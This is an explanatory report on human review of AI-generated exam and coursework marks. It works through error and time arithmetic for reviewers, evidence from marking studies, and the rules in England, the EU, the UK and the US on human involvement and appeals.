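The board also needs seeds with correct machine marks, to find out how often the reviewer spoils a good mark. Say that there are 50 of these and the reviewer wrongly changes one, or 2%. The formula for the override rate can then be turned round to estimate how many machine marks were wrong to begin with:

e = (override rate − f) / (d − f)

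As before, d is the share of wrong marks that the reviewer changes (0.70), and f is the share of correct marks that the reviewer changes (0.02). If the reviewer changed 54 of the 1,000 real marks, then e, the share of machine marks that were wrong, is (0.054 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 0.05. About 50 machine marks were therefore wrong, of which the reviewer corrected 35 and missed 15. The reviewer also changed 19 of the 950 correct marks to wrong ones, so 34 marks were wrong after review.

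These results are uncertain. With a detection rate anywhere between 46% and 88%, the number of missed errors could range from about 5 to about 42. The 2% is even less certain, because one change in 50 is compatible with a true rate of almost 11%. At a rate of 5.4%, all 54 of the reviewer's changes could have been mistakes. A small scheme can identify a reviewer who approves everything, but it cannot reliably measure how many errors remain.

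The choice of seeded errors also affects the measured detection rate. Beck's online workers were much better at catching wrong digits than errors that required them to apply the definitions, so a board that seeds mostly addition slips will get an inflated rate. It should seed the kinds of error its own machine makes, in realistic proportions. It should also count an error as caught only if the final mark is within the tolerance, because an anchored reviewer may notice a wrong mark but correct it only partly.

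Reviewers can learn to recognise seeds. An old script may refer to last year's question or have a candidate number in an unfamiliar format. The planted error may be larger than the machine's usual ones, or a person may have written the justification in a style unlike the machine's. Reviewers may also meet the same seed twice or compare notes with colleagues. A teacher who knows the class will spot an invented student, so seeding suits large, anonymous exams better than classrooms. Once reviewers can pick out the seeds, they can check those carefully and rush the other scripts, which raises the measured detection rate even though they catch fewer real errors.

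Using fresh answers from the current exam makes seeds harder to recognise, but a planted wrong mark could end up on a real student's record. A senior examiner should first settle the student's actual mark and lock it. The software can then put a copy of the answer in the queue under a dummy number that isn't linked to the student's results, so approving the planted mark doesn't affect the student. Staff also have to remove the seeds before they calculate averages and override rates or retrain the model, because otherwise the model would be trained on errors it never made.

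Seeding may improve reviewers' attention as well as measure it. Research on watching for rare signals suggests that people are less likely to miss an error when errors are more common. The board should tell reviewers that the queue contains seeds, both to get this benefit and to avoid the loss of trust that secret tests could cause.

### Limiting the workload

A teacher with 90 essays of 1,500 words needs about nine hours to read them. A limit of two hours a day would spread the work over five days. The argument for a limit is based on research on loss of attention, but a limit means that students wait longer or the school pays for more reviewers. Extra reviewers also differ in how harshly they grade.

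Seeds could help an exam board choose the limit, but the board would need results from more than one session before changing anyone's hours. Suppose the reviewer who caught 14 of 20 had caught nine of the first ten and five of the last ten. Tiredness could explain the drop, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven.

A limit on hours achieves little if the deadline stays the same, because reviewers will read faster. The pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues gave the AI's figure more weight when they had a countdown. Managers therefore have to base the deadline or the number of reviewers on a realistic reading time for each script. Shuffling the scripts for each session takes little effort and stops the students at the end of the alphabet from always getting the tired reviewer, though it does not prevent tiredness.

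### A second reviewer for changed and borderline marks

A second person who checks every changed mark can undo mistaken changes. In the example with 1,000 real scripts, this would take 54 extra readings and could restore the 19 correct marks that the first reviewer changed. It would not find the 15 errors that the first reviewer missed, because those marks never changed. Checking only changed marks also gives reviewers a reason to leave a doubtful mark alone, since changing it makes work for a colleague and invites criticism. The second reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of unchanged marks, without being able to see which marks the first reviewer changed.

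Borderline marks need a second look because a one-mark error there can change a grade. If 100 of the 1,000 scripts fall within one mark of a boundary, checking them adds 10% to the reading. The check has to cover scripts on both sides of the boundary, because checking only those just below it, as in Texas's automatic re-marking, can only raise grades.

The second reviewer should judge the work before seeing the machine's mark or the first reviewer's, or both people may drift towards the same wrong mark. Independence matters for the first reviewer too. According to the University of Cambridge, researchers who tested language models on psychology assignments suggested that large gaps between AI and human marks could be used to identify work that needs another human marker. If the first reviewer lowers a mark from 14 to 11 after seeing the machine's mark of 10, the gap shrinks from four marks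 to one and the essay is not sent to a second reviewer.

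## Time saved and errors caught

Most of these measures make review more thorough by slowing it down. Schools and universities usually buy machine markers to save time, so they need to know how much time they still save when reviewers are careful, and how many wrong marks reviewers miss if they hurry.

### Counting errors and hours

As before, e is the share of machine marks that are wrong, d is the share of those that reviewers correct, and f is the share of correct marks that reviewers spoil. After review, the share of marks still wrong is:

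residual error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the errors that reviewers miss, and the second covers the errors they introduce. An error that a reviewer only partly corrects still counts as a miss.

Staff time has four parts:

total time = setup + (scripts × review time per script) + corrections + appeals

Setup includes refining the rubric, scanning the work, and marking a sample by hand to test the machine. Corrections add the minutes a reviewer spends changing a mark and rewriting the comment. Appeals come after marks are released, often weeks later and handled by someone else, so estimates of time saved can easily omit them.

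### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A department has 1,000 scripts, and a person needs 10 minutes to mark each one unaided, or 167 hours in total. The machine gets 10% of the marks wrong. Reviewers correct 80% of the errors they meet if they spend eight minutes on a script, but only 20% if they spend one minute. In a third approach, the department accepts the 200 marks with the highest confidence, 5% of which are wrong, and carefully reviews the other 800.

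| Approach | Hours of review | Wrong marks left if f = 0 | Wrong marks left if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review of every mark | 133 | 20 | 29 |
| Quick approval of every mark | 17 | 80 | 89 |
| 200 marks accepted unseen, 800 carefully reviewed | 107 | 28 | 35 |

In the third row, the accepted marks include 10 errors. The other 800 include 90, of which reviewers miss 18.

Compared with marking by hand, careful review saves 33 hours (a fifth of the time) and quick approval saves 150 hours (nine-tenths). Both satisfy a rule that a person must approve every mark, so a supplier could truthfully advertise the larger saving for a system with mandatory approval.

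Compared with quick approval, careful review takes 117 more hours and corrects 60 more marks, or nearly two hours for each extra correction. That may be too long for a weekly quiz but well worth it for a final exam. The third approach skips careful review of the 200 high-confidence marks, which would take 27 hours and correct eight errors. That is more than three hours per correction, compared with about an hour and a half for the other 800 marks.

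If reviewers also spoil 1% of the correct marks they see, careful review leaves 29 wrong marks instead of 20. Quick approval now removes only 11 of the original 100 errors. The gap between careful review and the third approach narrows from eight marks to about six, because reviewers can't spoil the marks that the third approach leaves unreviewed.

As machines improve, the correct marks that reviewers wrongly change matter more. Suppose a better machine gets 10 of 1,000 scripts wrong. Careful reviewers would correct eight of those errors but spoil about 10 of the 990 correct marks, so after 133 hours of review the department would have 12 wrong marks instead of 10. Review reduces the number of errors only if e × d is larger than (1 − e) × f, where e is the machine's error rate, d is the share of errors that reviewers correct, and f is the share of correct marks that they spoil. With d at 80%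 and f at 1%, careful review helps only if the machine is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

The comparison with hand marking also needs its error rate. If people working unaided would get 3% of these scripts wrong, careful review with f at 1% produces marks of about the same quality in less time. If they would get only 1% wrong, the department saves 33 hours but ends up with 19 more wrong marks.

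### Setup and appeals

Suppose setup takes 10 hours, each correction adds three minutes, and half of the remaining wrong marks lead to a 30-minute appeal. With f back at zero, careful review takes 152 hours in all, and the saving falls from 33 hours to about 14. Hand marking would also cause some appeals, so the true saving is a little larger.

On the same assumptions, quick approval takes 48 hours, including 20 spent on appeals. This is still by far the least staff time of any approach. The case against it therefore has to rest on the 80 students who receive wrong marks, half of whom never complain, rather than on the staff time that careless review will require later.

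Small classes save little time. Careful review here saves two minutes a script, or one hour for a class of 30. Staff on the machine-learning course with two gates spent 15 to 30 minutes reviewing each rubric, which would take up a quarter to a half of that hour.

### Deadlines and queues

The time a department can spend reviewing each script usually depends on the number of scripts, the number of reviewers and the deadline. Four reviewers with 35 hours each can spend 8.4 minutes on each of 1,000 scripts. If one falls ill and the deadline stays the same, the other three can spend only 6.3 minutes on each.

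Nobody knows exactly how detection falls as reviewers speed up. If it falls in a straight line between the two points in the example, reviewers with 6.3 minutes per script correct about 65% of the errors and leave 35 wrong marks. Accepting 200 marks unseen and reviewing the rest properly would take about the same time and leave 28 wrong marks. A department short of time might therefore get more marks right by reviewing fewer scripts more carefully, but only if its estimate of the machine's risk of error is sound. The 200 students would also get marks that no person had checked.

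Coursework that arrives every week can create a backlog. Suppose reviewers have 40 hours a week, enough for 300 scripts at eight minutes each, but 330 arrive. The 30 left over in the first week cause little concern, but after ten weeks 300 are waiting. If all the marks are due at the end of the following week, the reviewers have to finish those 300 and the 330 new scripts, which leaves 3.8 minutes for each. If they had reviewed all 330 scripts every week, they would have had 7.3 minutes for each.

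A faster machine does not get results to students sooner when human review is the slowest step. If the machine drafts a mark in 30 seconds, it finishes 1,000 scripts in about eight hours, while four reviewers working at eight minutes a script need about 33 hours each. A machine ten times as fast would finish in 50 minutes, but students would get their results at the same time. Current systems are already fast. The one in *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) typically returns a mark and comments on an open-ended answer in about six seconds.

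A more accurate machine reduces errors but saves little time. If its error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the same careful review leaves 10 wrong marks instead of 20 and involves fewer corrections, but each script takes just as long to read. Review hours fall substantially only if the department decides that the machine is accurate enough to justify lighter review.

Williamson explains that exam boards have to mark public exams within a narrow window and do not consider it feasible to check every script even now. Williamson lists faster results among the possible benefits of AI marking. A board that reviewed every machine mark would get faster results only if its reviewers worked faster than its examiners do today.

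### Can full review save any time?

Williamson compares ways to use AI in marking, and the first remark about having a person review every response is "No efficiency gain". The paper presents the remarks as initial observations and gives no timings for this one, so it is an expert's expectation rather than a measurement.

Machine marking is attractive mainly because it produces many decisions cheaply, and much of that advantage disappears if a person has to make each decision again. Williamson wants exam boards to measure the whole process, because a saving at one stage can create costs at another, such as investigating wrong marks. Casabianca and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, warn that testing an off-the-shelf language model properly is slow and expensive, even though running it is easy. Schneider and colleagues recommend repeating such tests for every exam, using new answers that people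 have marked. English exam boards write new questions each session, so they would pay much of the setup cost every time.

Checking can be quicker than marking, because software can do some of the marker's work of finding the relevant passage, judging it, adding up the marks and perhaps writing a comment. The time saved depends on how independently the reviewer works. Someone who judges an essay before seeing the machine's mark still has to read and judge all of it, so Williamson's remark is nearly right for that kind of review. It seems too strong for short answers, where the software can point to a number or phrase that a person can verify quickly.

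The other reply is that having the system draft feedback saves time separately from marking. This may be true in a classroom or a university course, where writing comments can take longer than deciding the mark. Automated feedback offers little to the exam boards Williamson was writing about, because GCSE and A level examiners do not write comments for students to learn from.

### Quicker marking with highlighted answers

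Some measurements support the first reply. Sil, Chaudhuri and Raman (2024), in *Can AI assistance aid in the grading of handwritten answer sheets?*, recorded how long 17 graders took to grade 468 scripts from five real university exams. Their software cropped out each handwritten answer and, on half the scripts, tried to highlight keywords that the instructor had entered beforehand. It did not suggest marks. The graders saw no timer.

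With highlighting, graders took 31% less time per answer on average. The saving was 34% for short and numerical answers but 23% for long ones. On one exam, highlighting saved no time on three of the ten questions, including two that required graders to follow the student's whole explanation.

The 31% time saving is probably an overestimate. Sil and colleagues compared scripts without highlighting with those on which the software had found at least one keyword, but left out scripts on which it had searched and found none. The omitted scripts are likely to include more messy handwriting and more answers that missed the point, which may both take longer to grade. The figure also excludes the instructor's time for entering keywords and setting up the pages. The tool's developers took the measurements themselves and did not test whether the faster marks were as accurate, so d and f need to be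 measured alongside the time saved.

### Better feedback in the same time

A randomised trial at the University of Michigan provides the best evidence on drafted feedback. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested a system called FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The students wrote two essays and revised each one after receiving comments on a draft.

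For each rubric criterion, FeedbackWriter highlights the sentences that seem relevant, judges whether the essay meets the criterion, and drafts a comment. The final comment box stays empty until the teaching assistant inserts a suggestion or writes something. The researchers randomly divided the teaching assistants and their classes into two groups. For the first essay, one group used FeedbackWriter and the other used a similar screen with the same rubric and a bank of past comments but no AI suggestions. The groups swapped for the second essay.

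The assistants spent about as long on each essay with the AI as without it. The researchers took the times from the software's log, counting from the first action on an essay to the last. These times include reviewing the AI's suggestions but not preparing the rubrics with the instructors. In interviews, the assistants still said that the suggestions saved time, and one described giving feedback as "much quicker with the AI". Teachers' survey estimates of the time they save may therefore be a poor substitute for logged times.

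In the same time, the assistants wrote an average of 286 words of feedback per essay, compared with 157. Students who received the longer feedback scored about five percentage points higher on their revised essays, or half a standard deviation, after adjustment for the quality of the first draft. But the two groups did equally well on a later test of the same economics material.

One weakness is that a language model scored the essays using the same method FeedbackWriter used to judge them, so students who followed FeedbackWriter's suggestions were partly writing to suit the method that would score them. An expert who independently judged 60 of the essays agreed with the model on about 85% of criteria, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is less certain. Checking those essays carefully against the 35-item rubric took the expert more than 13 hours, or at least 13 minutes an essay.

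Lu and colleagues' trial found a gain in feedback but not in marking. The assistants overrode 11.3% of the AI's judgements, and marks varied less between assistants when they used it. But that could be because they saw the same suggestions, and the trial did not test whether the final marks were more accurate.

In the trial, assistants changed an average of 4.74 AI judgements on each first draft of the first essay but only 0.67 on each first draft of the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics. One criterion for the second essay originally asked for policies "as discussed in class", which the model had no information about, and the revised version listed them. The essays were on different subjects, so the rubric may not explain the whole drop.

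In the machine-learning course where assistants saw an AI draft only after marking, Mahinpei and colleagues also found that assistants wrote more feedback with AI help, but not significantly faster. Comments were about 40 characters longer on average, counting a missing comment as zero, while the time per character did not change significantly. This suggests that the assistants spent more time on feedback in total. The timer started after marking, so the experiment could not have detected any time saved on marking itself. As in Michigan, the researchers had built the tool themselves. Students found the comments equally useful with and without AI help.

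Staff in Jisc's pilot came to a similar view, though they did not time anyone. Jisc's Tom Moule told Times Higher Education that AI may let academics "do more with the same" by giving richer and faster feedback for no extra effort. That would benefit students, but it would not shorten staff hours.

AI does seem to save teachers time on work other than marking. In the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, teachers using Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week preparing lessons, compared with 3.3 hours for teachers without it. Planning has an advantage over marking because a teacher can check one lesson plan and use it with 30 pupils, whereas 30 essays each need their own check.

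### Large savings from reading less

The largest savings come from systems in which people do only a small part of the judging. No More Marking, a British company, uses comparative judgement, in which a judge sees two pieces of writing and picks the better one. A statistical model turns many of these choices into a score for each pupil. The company now recommends that AI make 90% of the choices.

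No More Marking's *An AI marking case study* describes a teacher who assessed magazine articles by 26 pupils aged 13 and 14. The teacher made 26 comparisons, so each article came up twice, and recorded a spoken comment on each article for the AI to write up. The software logged an average of 41.5 seconds per comparison, including the comments, or 18 minutes in total. The company contrasts this with at least four hours for traditional marking, but the author estimated that figure from memory of teaching English, and nobody timed this teacher marking the same work by hand.

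At 250 words a minute, a teacher could read about 170 words in 41.5 seconds, with no time left for speaking. The teacher had already read drafts and knew the class well, and No More Marking accepts that unfamiliar work would take longer. Even so, the teacher's pace was closer to the quick approval in the worked example than to the careful review. The teacher agreed with the AI 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. No More Marking points out that the pupils were close in ability, which makes any two articles hard to separate, and that the teacher was happy with the final scores. But nobody checked those scores against careful independent marking, so the error rate is unknown.

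Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports a larger case from the same company. One head of department spent an hour and 12 minutes reviewing the work of 269 pupils, about 16 seconds per pupil. The company considered this enough to validate the AI's other decisions. A review this brief might reveal that the AI was ranking essays very badly, much as a sample check would, but it gives the reviewer little chance to notice that one pupil's score is wrong.

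### Savings that nobody timed

Some published time savings are estimated without timing anyone. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback* uses word counts because there was no record of how long educators had spent writing their comments. The educators' reusable comments came to 985 words, and the text that people supplied to the AI came to 356. Assuming equal effort per word, the system was 2.77 times as efficient. The calculation leaves out any time spent reviewing what the AI wrote. The savings reported for Pensieve also come from a formula instead of from timing reviewers.

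Comparing machine and human marks can also be useful when it saves no time. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac, 2025) compares marks from two GPT models with those an instructor and two teaching assistants had already given to 70 handwritten exams of six questions each. The models marked every answer 100 times under each combination of settings, and the researchers averaged the results. When the prompt included model answers, the machine and human totals correlated at 0.80 or higher. The correlation on single questions was as low as 0.45, and the machine marks tended to be higher than the human marks.

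The researchers mention efficiency as a benefit but did not measure whether the AI saves time. They propose using it as a "second grader" that picks out exams for people to mark again. This would add work, because staff would still mark all 70 exams by hand, and someone would also have to photograph 420 answers and run the software.

One of Olivos and colleagues' rules selects exams for checking when the gap between the two totals is unusually large compared with the other gaps. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the rule selects about 5% of exams, or three or four out of 70, so a careless marker would trigger about as many checks as a careful one. An exam office could avoid this by setting a fixed tolerance, as in parallel marking. If an exam takes 20 minutes to mark, marking four of them again adds 80 minutes to 23 hours of hand marking. That is little extra time for a chance to correct the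 human marker's worst mistakes, but Olivos and colleagues did not test how many of the selected exams had a wrong human mark.

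## Rules that require a human decision, and what happens on appeal

When a department approves 1,000 machine marks in 17 hours, a person has signed off each one, but whether that satisfies the rules depends on where the department is and what the marks are for. Exam boards in England answer to a regulator that forbids marking by AI alone. Universities there are subject mainly to data protection law and a complaints adjudicator. The European Union has a separate law on AI that covers marking at every level of education.

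### England's ban on AI as the sole marker

In September 2023, Ofqual told the exam boards it regulates that AI may not be the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) gave two reasons in a policy paper the following April. Its rules require a human judgement in marking decisions, and it was unwilling to risk bias, inaccuracy and unexplained marks in exams that affect students' futures. Better evidence about AI marking could address the second reason but not the first, because even a machine that made no mistakes would not meet the requirement for human judgement.

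The requirement comes from a definition in Ofqual's general conditions, the rules that exam boards must follow. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", using set criteria to judge what a learner has achieved. Gateway, an awarding body, concludes that software cannot be an assessor, even where a college does the marking. Since the definition includes reviews, a board that used a second model to review complaints about the first model's marking would seem to break the same rule.

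Some marking software falls outside the ban. Ofqual's 2024 paper treats a system as AI if it is adaptive (it can go beyond the purpose its designers had in mind) and autonomous (it can make decisions without a person). Software that follows a marking scheme set entirely by experts is neither, so a program that awards a mark for the answer "oxygen" needs no human marker. A neural network that stops learning once it is in use is harder to classify, because it does not adapt during the exam but follows rules that no expert wrote.

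Ofqual can punish boards that break its conditions. Its chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told the House of Commons Education Committee that it had taken 26 enforcement actions of all kinds in 2025 (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

Ofqual published an updated policy on 16 July 2026. In its announcement, reprinted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, Ofqual said the regulatory approach "remains the same". The emphasis changed, however. On the policy's web page, Ofqual kept its five objectives, such as fairness for students and public confidence, but added that AI could improve productivity and promote growth, and promised to keep its rules proportionate. Ofqual had already asked exam boards whether regulation was a barrier to innovative uses of AI, according to its *Regulatory efficiency report 2026* (2026).

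The update kept the ban. Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots for Marking* reports that in November 2026 Ofqual reminded exam boards that AI cannot be the only marker in any regulated assessment. RM, which is adding AI marking to its exam platform, observes in *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* that some countries want to move faster than Ofqual's requirements appear to allow.

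The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project that illustrates what the industry would like to do. AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, and the system sent low-confidence responses to people. The association argues that human oversight is essential but is no reason to avoid innovation. In a regulated English exam, the ban would apply to this design no matter how accurate it was, because no person would mark the high-confidence responses.

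### How much human involvement is enough

The word "sole" clearly excludes a system with no people in it, but it is unclear which other systems it excludes. Suppose one exam board has examiners approve the rubric and a set of trial marks, a second has people mark one response in ten, and a third has someone click to approve each mark. All three could argue that the machine is not working alone. Ofqual has not set a minimum reading time or a minimum share of responses that people must see, and Williamson leaves open whether statistical monitoring would count.

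Approving a mark with one click, without reading the answer, probably does not comply with Ofqual's ban. Ofqual bases the ban on the need for "a human based judgement to be used in marking decisions", and someone who does this has not judged the answer. This is an inference from the wording, and a board could reply that a senior examiner used human judgement in deciding to trust the system.

The rule for coursework is much clearer. Teachers mark some of the work that counts towards GCSEs and A levels, following guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the large exam boards. Under JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), schools may let teachers use AI to help with marking, but a person "must review all the work in its entirety" and decide what mark it deserves, whatever the AI suggested. That person remains responsible for the mark.

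But the guidance does not specify whether the teacher should read the work before or after seeing the machine's mark. A teacher could follow it fully and still be anchored by that mark, as many of the Greek teachers may have been. The guidance also does not require schools to keep the machine's mark, which would later show how far the teacher had relied on it.

In November 2026, the British press reported this permission as new, although the text dates from April 2025. Will Van Reyk, the director of innovation at a London school, called it preposterous, objecting that teachers had received no training, that they could use any chatbot, and that there was no evidence that general chatbots mark fairly. Head Topics reports that a JCQ spokesperson replied that AI must never be the "sole or primary" means of marking. "Primary" seems to go further than the written guidance, which forbids only sole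 marking. It is also unclear whether the machine or the teacher is the primary marker when the machine suggests a mark of 14 and the teacher reads the essay and agrees.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes at any level of education or vocational training, even if the results only determine what a student studies next. The category can therefore cover systems that grade weekly quizzes as well as those that grade final exams.

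The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision. One exemption covers tools that look for unusual patterns in decisions people have already made. The Act's preamble gives the example of a tool that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. A board that used AI only to check its examiners could probably rely on this exemption. It probably would not cover a system that shows a reviewer a draft mark, since the draft is meant to influence the result.

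For high-risk systems, the Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the supplier and the organisation using the system. The supplier has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, and ignoring or reversing that output in a particular case. The supplier also has to help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The school or exam board has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also tell students that it is using the system.

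None of this requires a person to examine every mark. The Act requires checks on individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A marking platform with an "approve all" button could therefore comply if it also showed clear warnings and the student's work, and made each mark easy to change. It is less clear whether a school that allowed reviewers only a few seconds per essay would have given them the necessary support.

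These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both backed a new date of 2 December 2027. Systems on the market before the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must eventually comply.

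A general chatbot may not be a high-risk system when a school acquires it, because its maker may not have intended it for marking. Under the Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the supplier's duties, including technical documentation and risk management. It is unclear whether one teacher pasting in essays for marking would count as such a change, but the risk is greater for a school that adopts the chatbot as its official marker. The Act can also apply to organisations outside the EU if people use a system's output inside it, so an English board with candidates in Spain may have to follow both English and EU rules.

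### Solely automated decisions under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to marking. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by an Irish trainee accountant, that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A mark that decides whether a student graduates would probably have such an effect, but a mark on a practice quiz would not.

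The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to give their own view, contest the result and have a human intervene. Consent is an awkward basis for marking, because a student who needs a qualification is hardly free to refuse.

One-click approval would not exempt a mark from Article 22. In guidance finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warn organisations against fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, which for an essay mark must include the essay itself. A reviewer who reads the work and agrees with the machine every time could still satisfy the test, though this would be hard to prove from the marks alone.

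A 2023 ruling may extend the rule further. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts, and banks used the result to decide on loans. The Court of Justice held that producing the figure was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a mark generated by a supplier's software might count as the decision if teachers nearly always approve it. However, the ruling concerned lending, and the court worried that people would otherwise have no remedy against the agency, whereas a student can at least complain to the university that issued the mark.

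### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can specify by regulation what does and does not count.

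One-click approval of unread work would be very unlikely to pass the test. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has advised that reviewers should weigh an AI system's recommendation and not routinely apply it. Reviewers again seem free to see the machine's mark first, so an approver who then read each essay could probably pass.

Failing the test now has milder consequences. The old rule prohibited solely automated significant decisions unless an exception applied, whereas the new one allows most of them if the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention if they ask for it. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. A nursing student's reflective essay about their own illness could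 contain such data.

A university could therefore let software decide marks without breaking this part of the law, provided it told students and offered the safeguards. Its legal position would be weaker if lecturers approved the software's marks without reviewing them, but the university told students that the lecturers had decided the marks and so offered no safeguards. An English exam board cannot let software decide marks for regulated qualifications, because Ofqual's ban also applies.

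### The United States

In the United States, requirements for human marking come mainly from the procedures of individual testing programmes. The programmes in Massachusetts and Texas have people mark some answers but do not require anyone to approve every machine mark.

California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, contain one of the most detailed legal definitions of human involvement. They cover businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including those about admission and credentials such as diplomas. Technology counts as replacing a human decision unless a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who clicked "approve" without reading the essay would not meet the requirement to analyse. Businesses must comply with the duties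 on automated decisions by 1 January 2027. The regulations do not cover public schools, so most marking in the state falls outside them.

### Academic judgement

Data protection law determines whether a student can ask for a person to be involved, while a separate principle in British universities limits what the student can complain about. A student in England or Wales who has exhausted a university's own procedures can go to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the OIA from considering any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement, and judges have taken a similar view. A student can therefore complain that an examiner was biased or never received the last chapter, but not that a dissertation marked at 58 deserved 65.

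Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe that universities could lose some of this protection if they rely on AI marking. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", and does not accept that a decision qualifies merely because an academic made it. Dickinson's argument combines these settled points with unsettled ones.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
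| The OIA cannot consider complaints about academic judgement | The 2004 Act |
| Academic judgement means a matter on which an expert's opinion is essential | The OIA's guidance |
| The OIA can examine the facts and whether the process was fair | The OIA's approach, as Dickinson describes it |
| Whether a person or a machine decided a mark is a question of fact | Dickinson's interpretation |
| A mark on which no expert formed a view is not protected | Dickinson's argument |

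The fourth step is persuasive because finding out whether a lecturer opened an essay requires records and witnesses but no knowledge of the subject. The last step is less certain because a university could argue that its experts exercised academic judgement when they wrote the rubric, tested the machine against their own marks and decided to rely on it. This defence would be stronger for one-word answers than for essays.

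The OIA has published one case close to this issue, in July 2025. An MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the university denied. The OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they marked the work than to the result of an AI-detection tool. Because the complaint was about feedback that the university said a person had written, the case does not decide what happens when a university admits that a machine proposed the mark. It does suggest that the marker's account will be important. Dickinson points out that this account changes once AI is officially part of the process. A lecturer who made notes before seeing the machine's mark would have much better evidence than one who can only remember clicking "approve".

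If the university lost the protection, the student would not necessarily get a higher mark. The OIA would still lack the expertise to mark a dissertation, so the natural remedy would be to have an academic mark it properly. The university could then defend the new mark as academic judgement. For one student, this might take a lecturer only an hour. If the same fault affected a whole year group, the university might have to re-mark hundreds of scripts long after the students had graduated.

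American courts apply a similar principle, in wording that fits Dickinson's argument. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Supreme Court told judges not to override a genuinely academic decision unless it departed so far from accepted norms as to show that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". The case concerned a student's dismissal from a public university, not AI marking, and the standard is hard for students to meet. Still, a log showing that a professor approved 30 essays in 45 seconds would be unusually direct evidence that the professor had exercised no judgement on them.

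### Who answers for an approved mark

Supporters of mandatory approval argue that it gives students someone to hold to account, because a model cannot explain itself to an appeals panel, apologise or be dismissed. A lecturer who has approved a mark has to be ready to defend it, which may encourage careful reading. JCQ's guidance reflects this view by keeping the human assessor responsible whatever the AI suggested. A comment article in FE News argues more broadly that a qualification is worth only as much as people's confidence in it, and that Ofqual's insistence on human judgement protects that confidence.

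Critics reply that an approver may take the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of preventing. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are often unable to provide the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it anyway makes a faulty system look legitimate. Green proposes that before public bodies adopt an algorithm, they show that it suits the task and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they plan to use. For marking, this would mean that before relying on reviewers' approval, an institution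 measures how many wrong marks they catch. Few institutions appear to have done this.

How fair it is to blame an approver for a wrong mark depends on what they controlled. Suppose a teaching assistant has one minute for each essay and approves a score that is five marks too low. The department set the deadline, and someone else may have written the prompt that made the machine mark too harshly. An assistant who had ten minutes and didn't open the essay has a much weaker excuse. If the machine was marking every essay half a mark low, neither assistant could have discovered this from one script, so the person who chose the system and decided how to monitor it should answer for that error.

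In public exams, a named approver is also somewhat artificial. Students in England do not normally know who marked their work, and they challenge a result through their school and the exam board. The board is responsible for the mark whether an examiner, a reviewer or software made the error. A named approver matters more in a university course, where the student can go and see the lecturer. There, the approver should at least be able to explain the mark and have the power to change it.

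### A fresh human marker

Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that Bauckham told MPs AI was not ready to mark alone, partly because its marks are hard to challenge. He thought students taking important exams should be able to ask why they received a particular mark. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that he also warned that the current appeals system, in which students can request a second human review, would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

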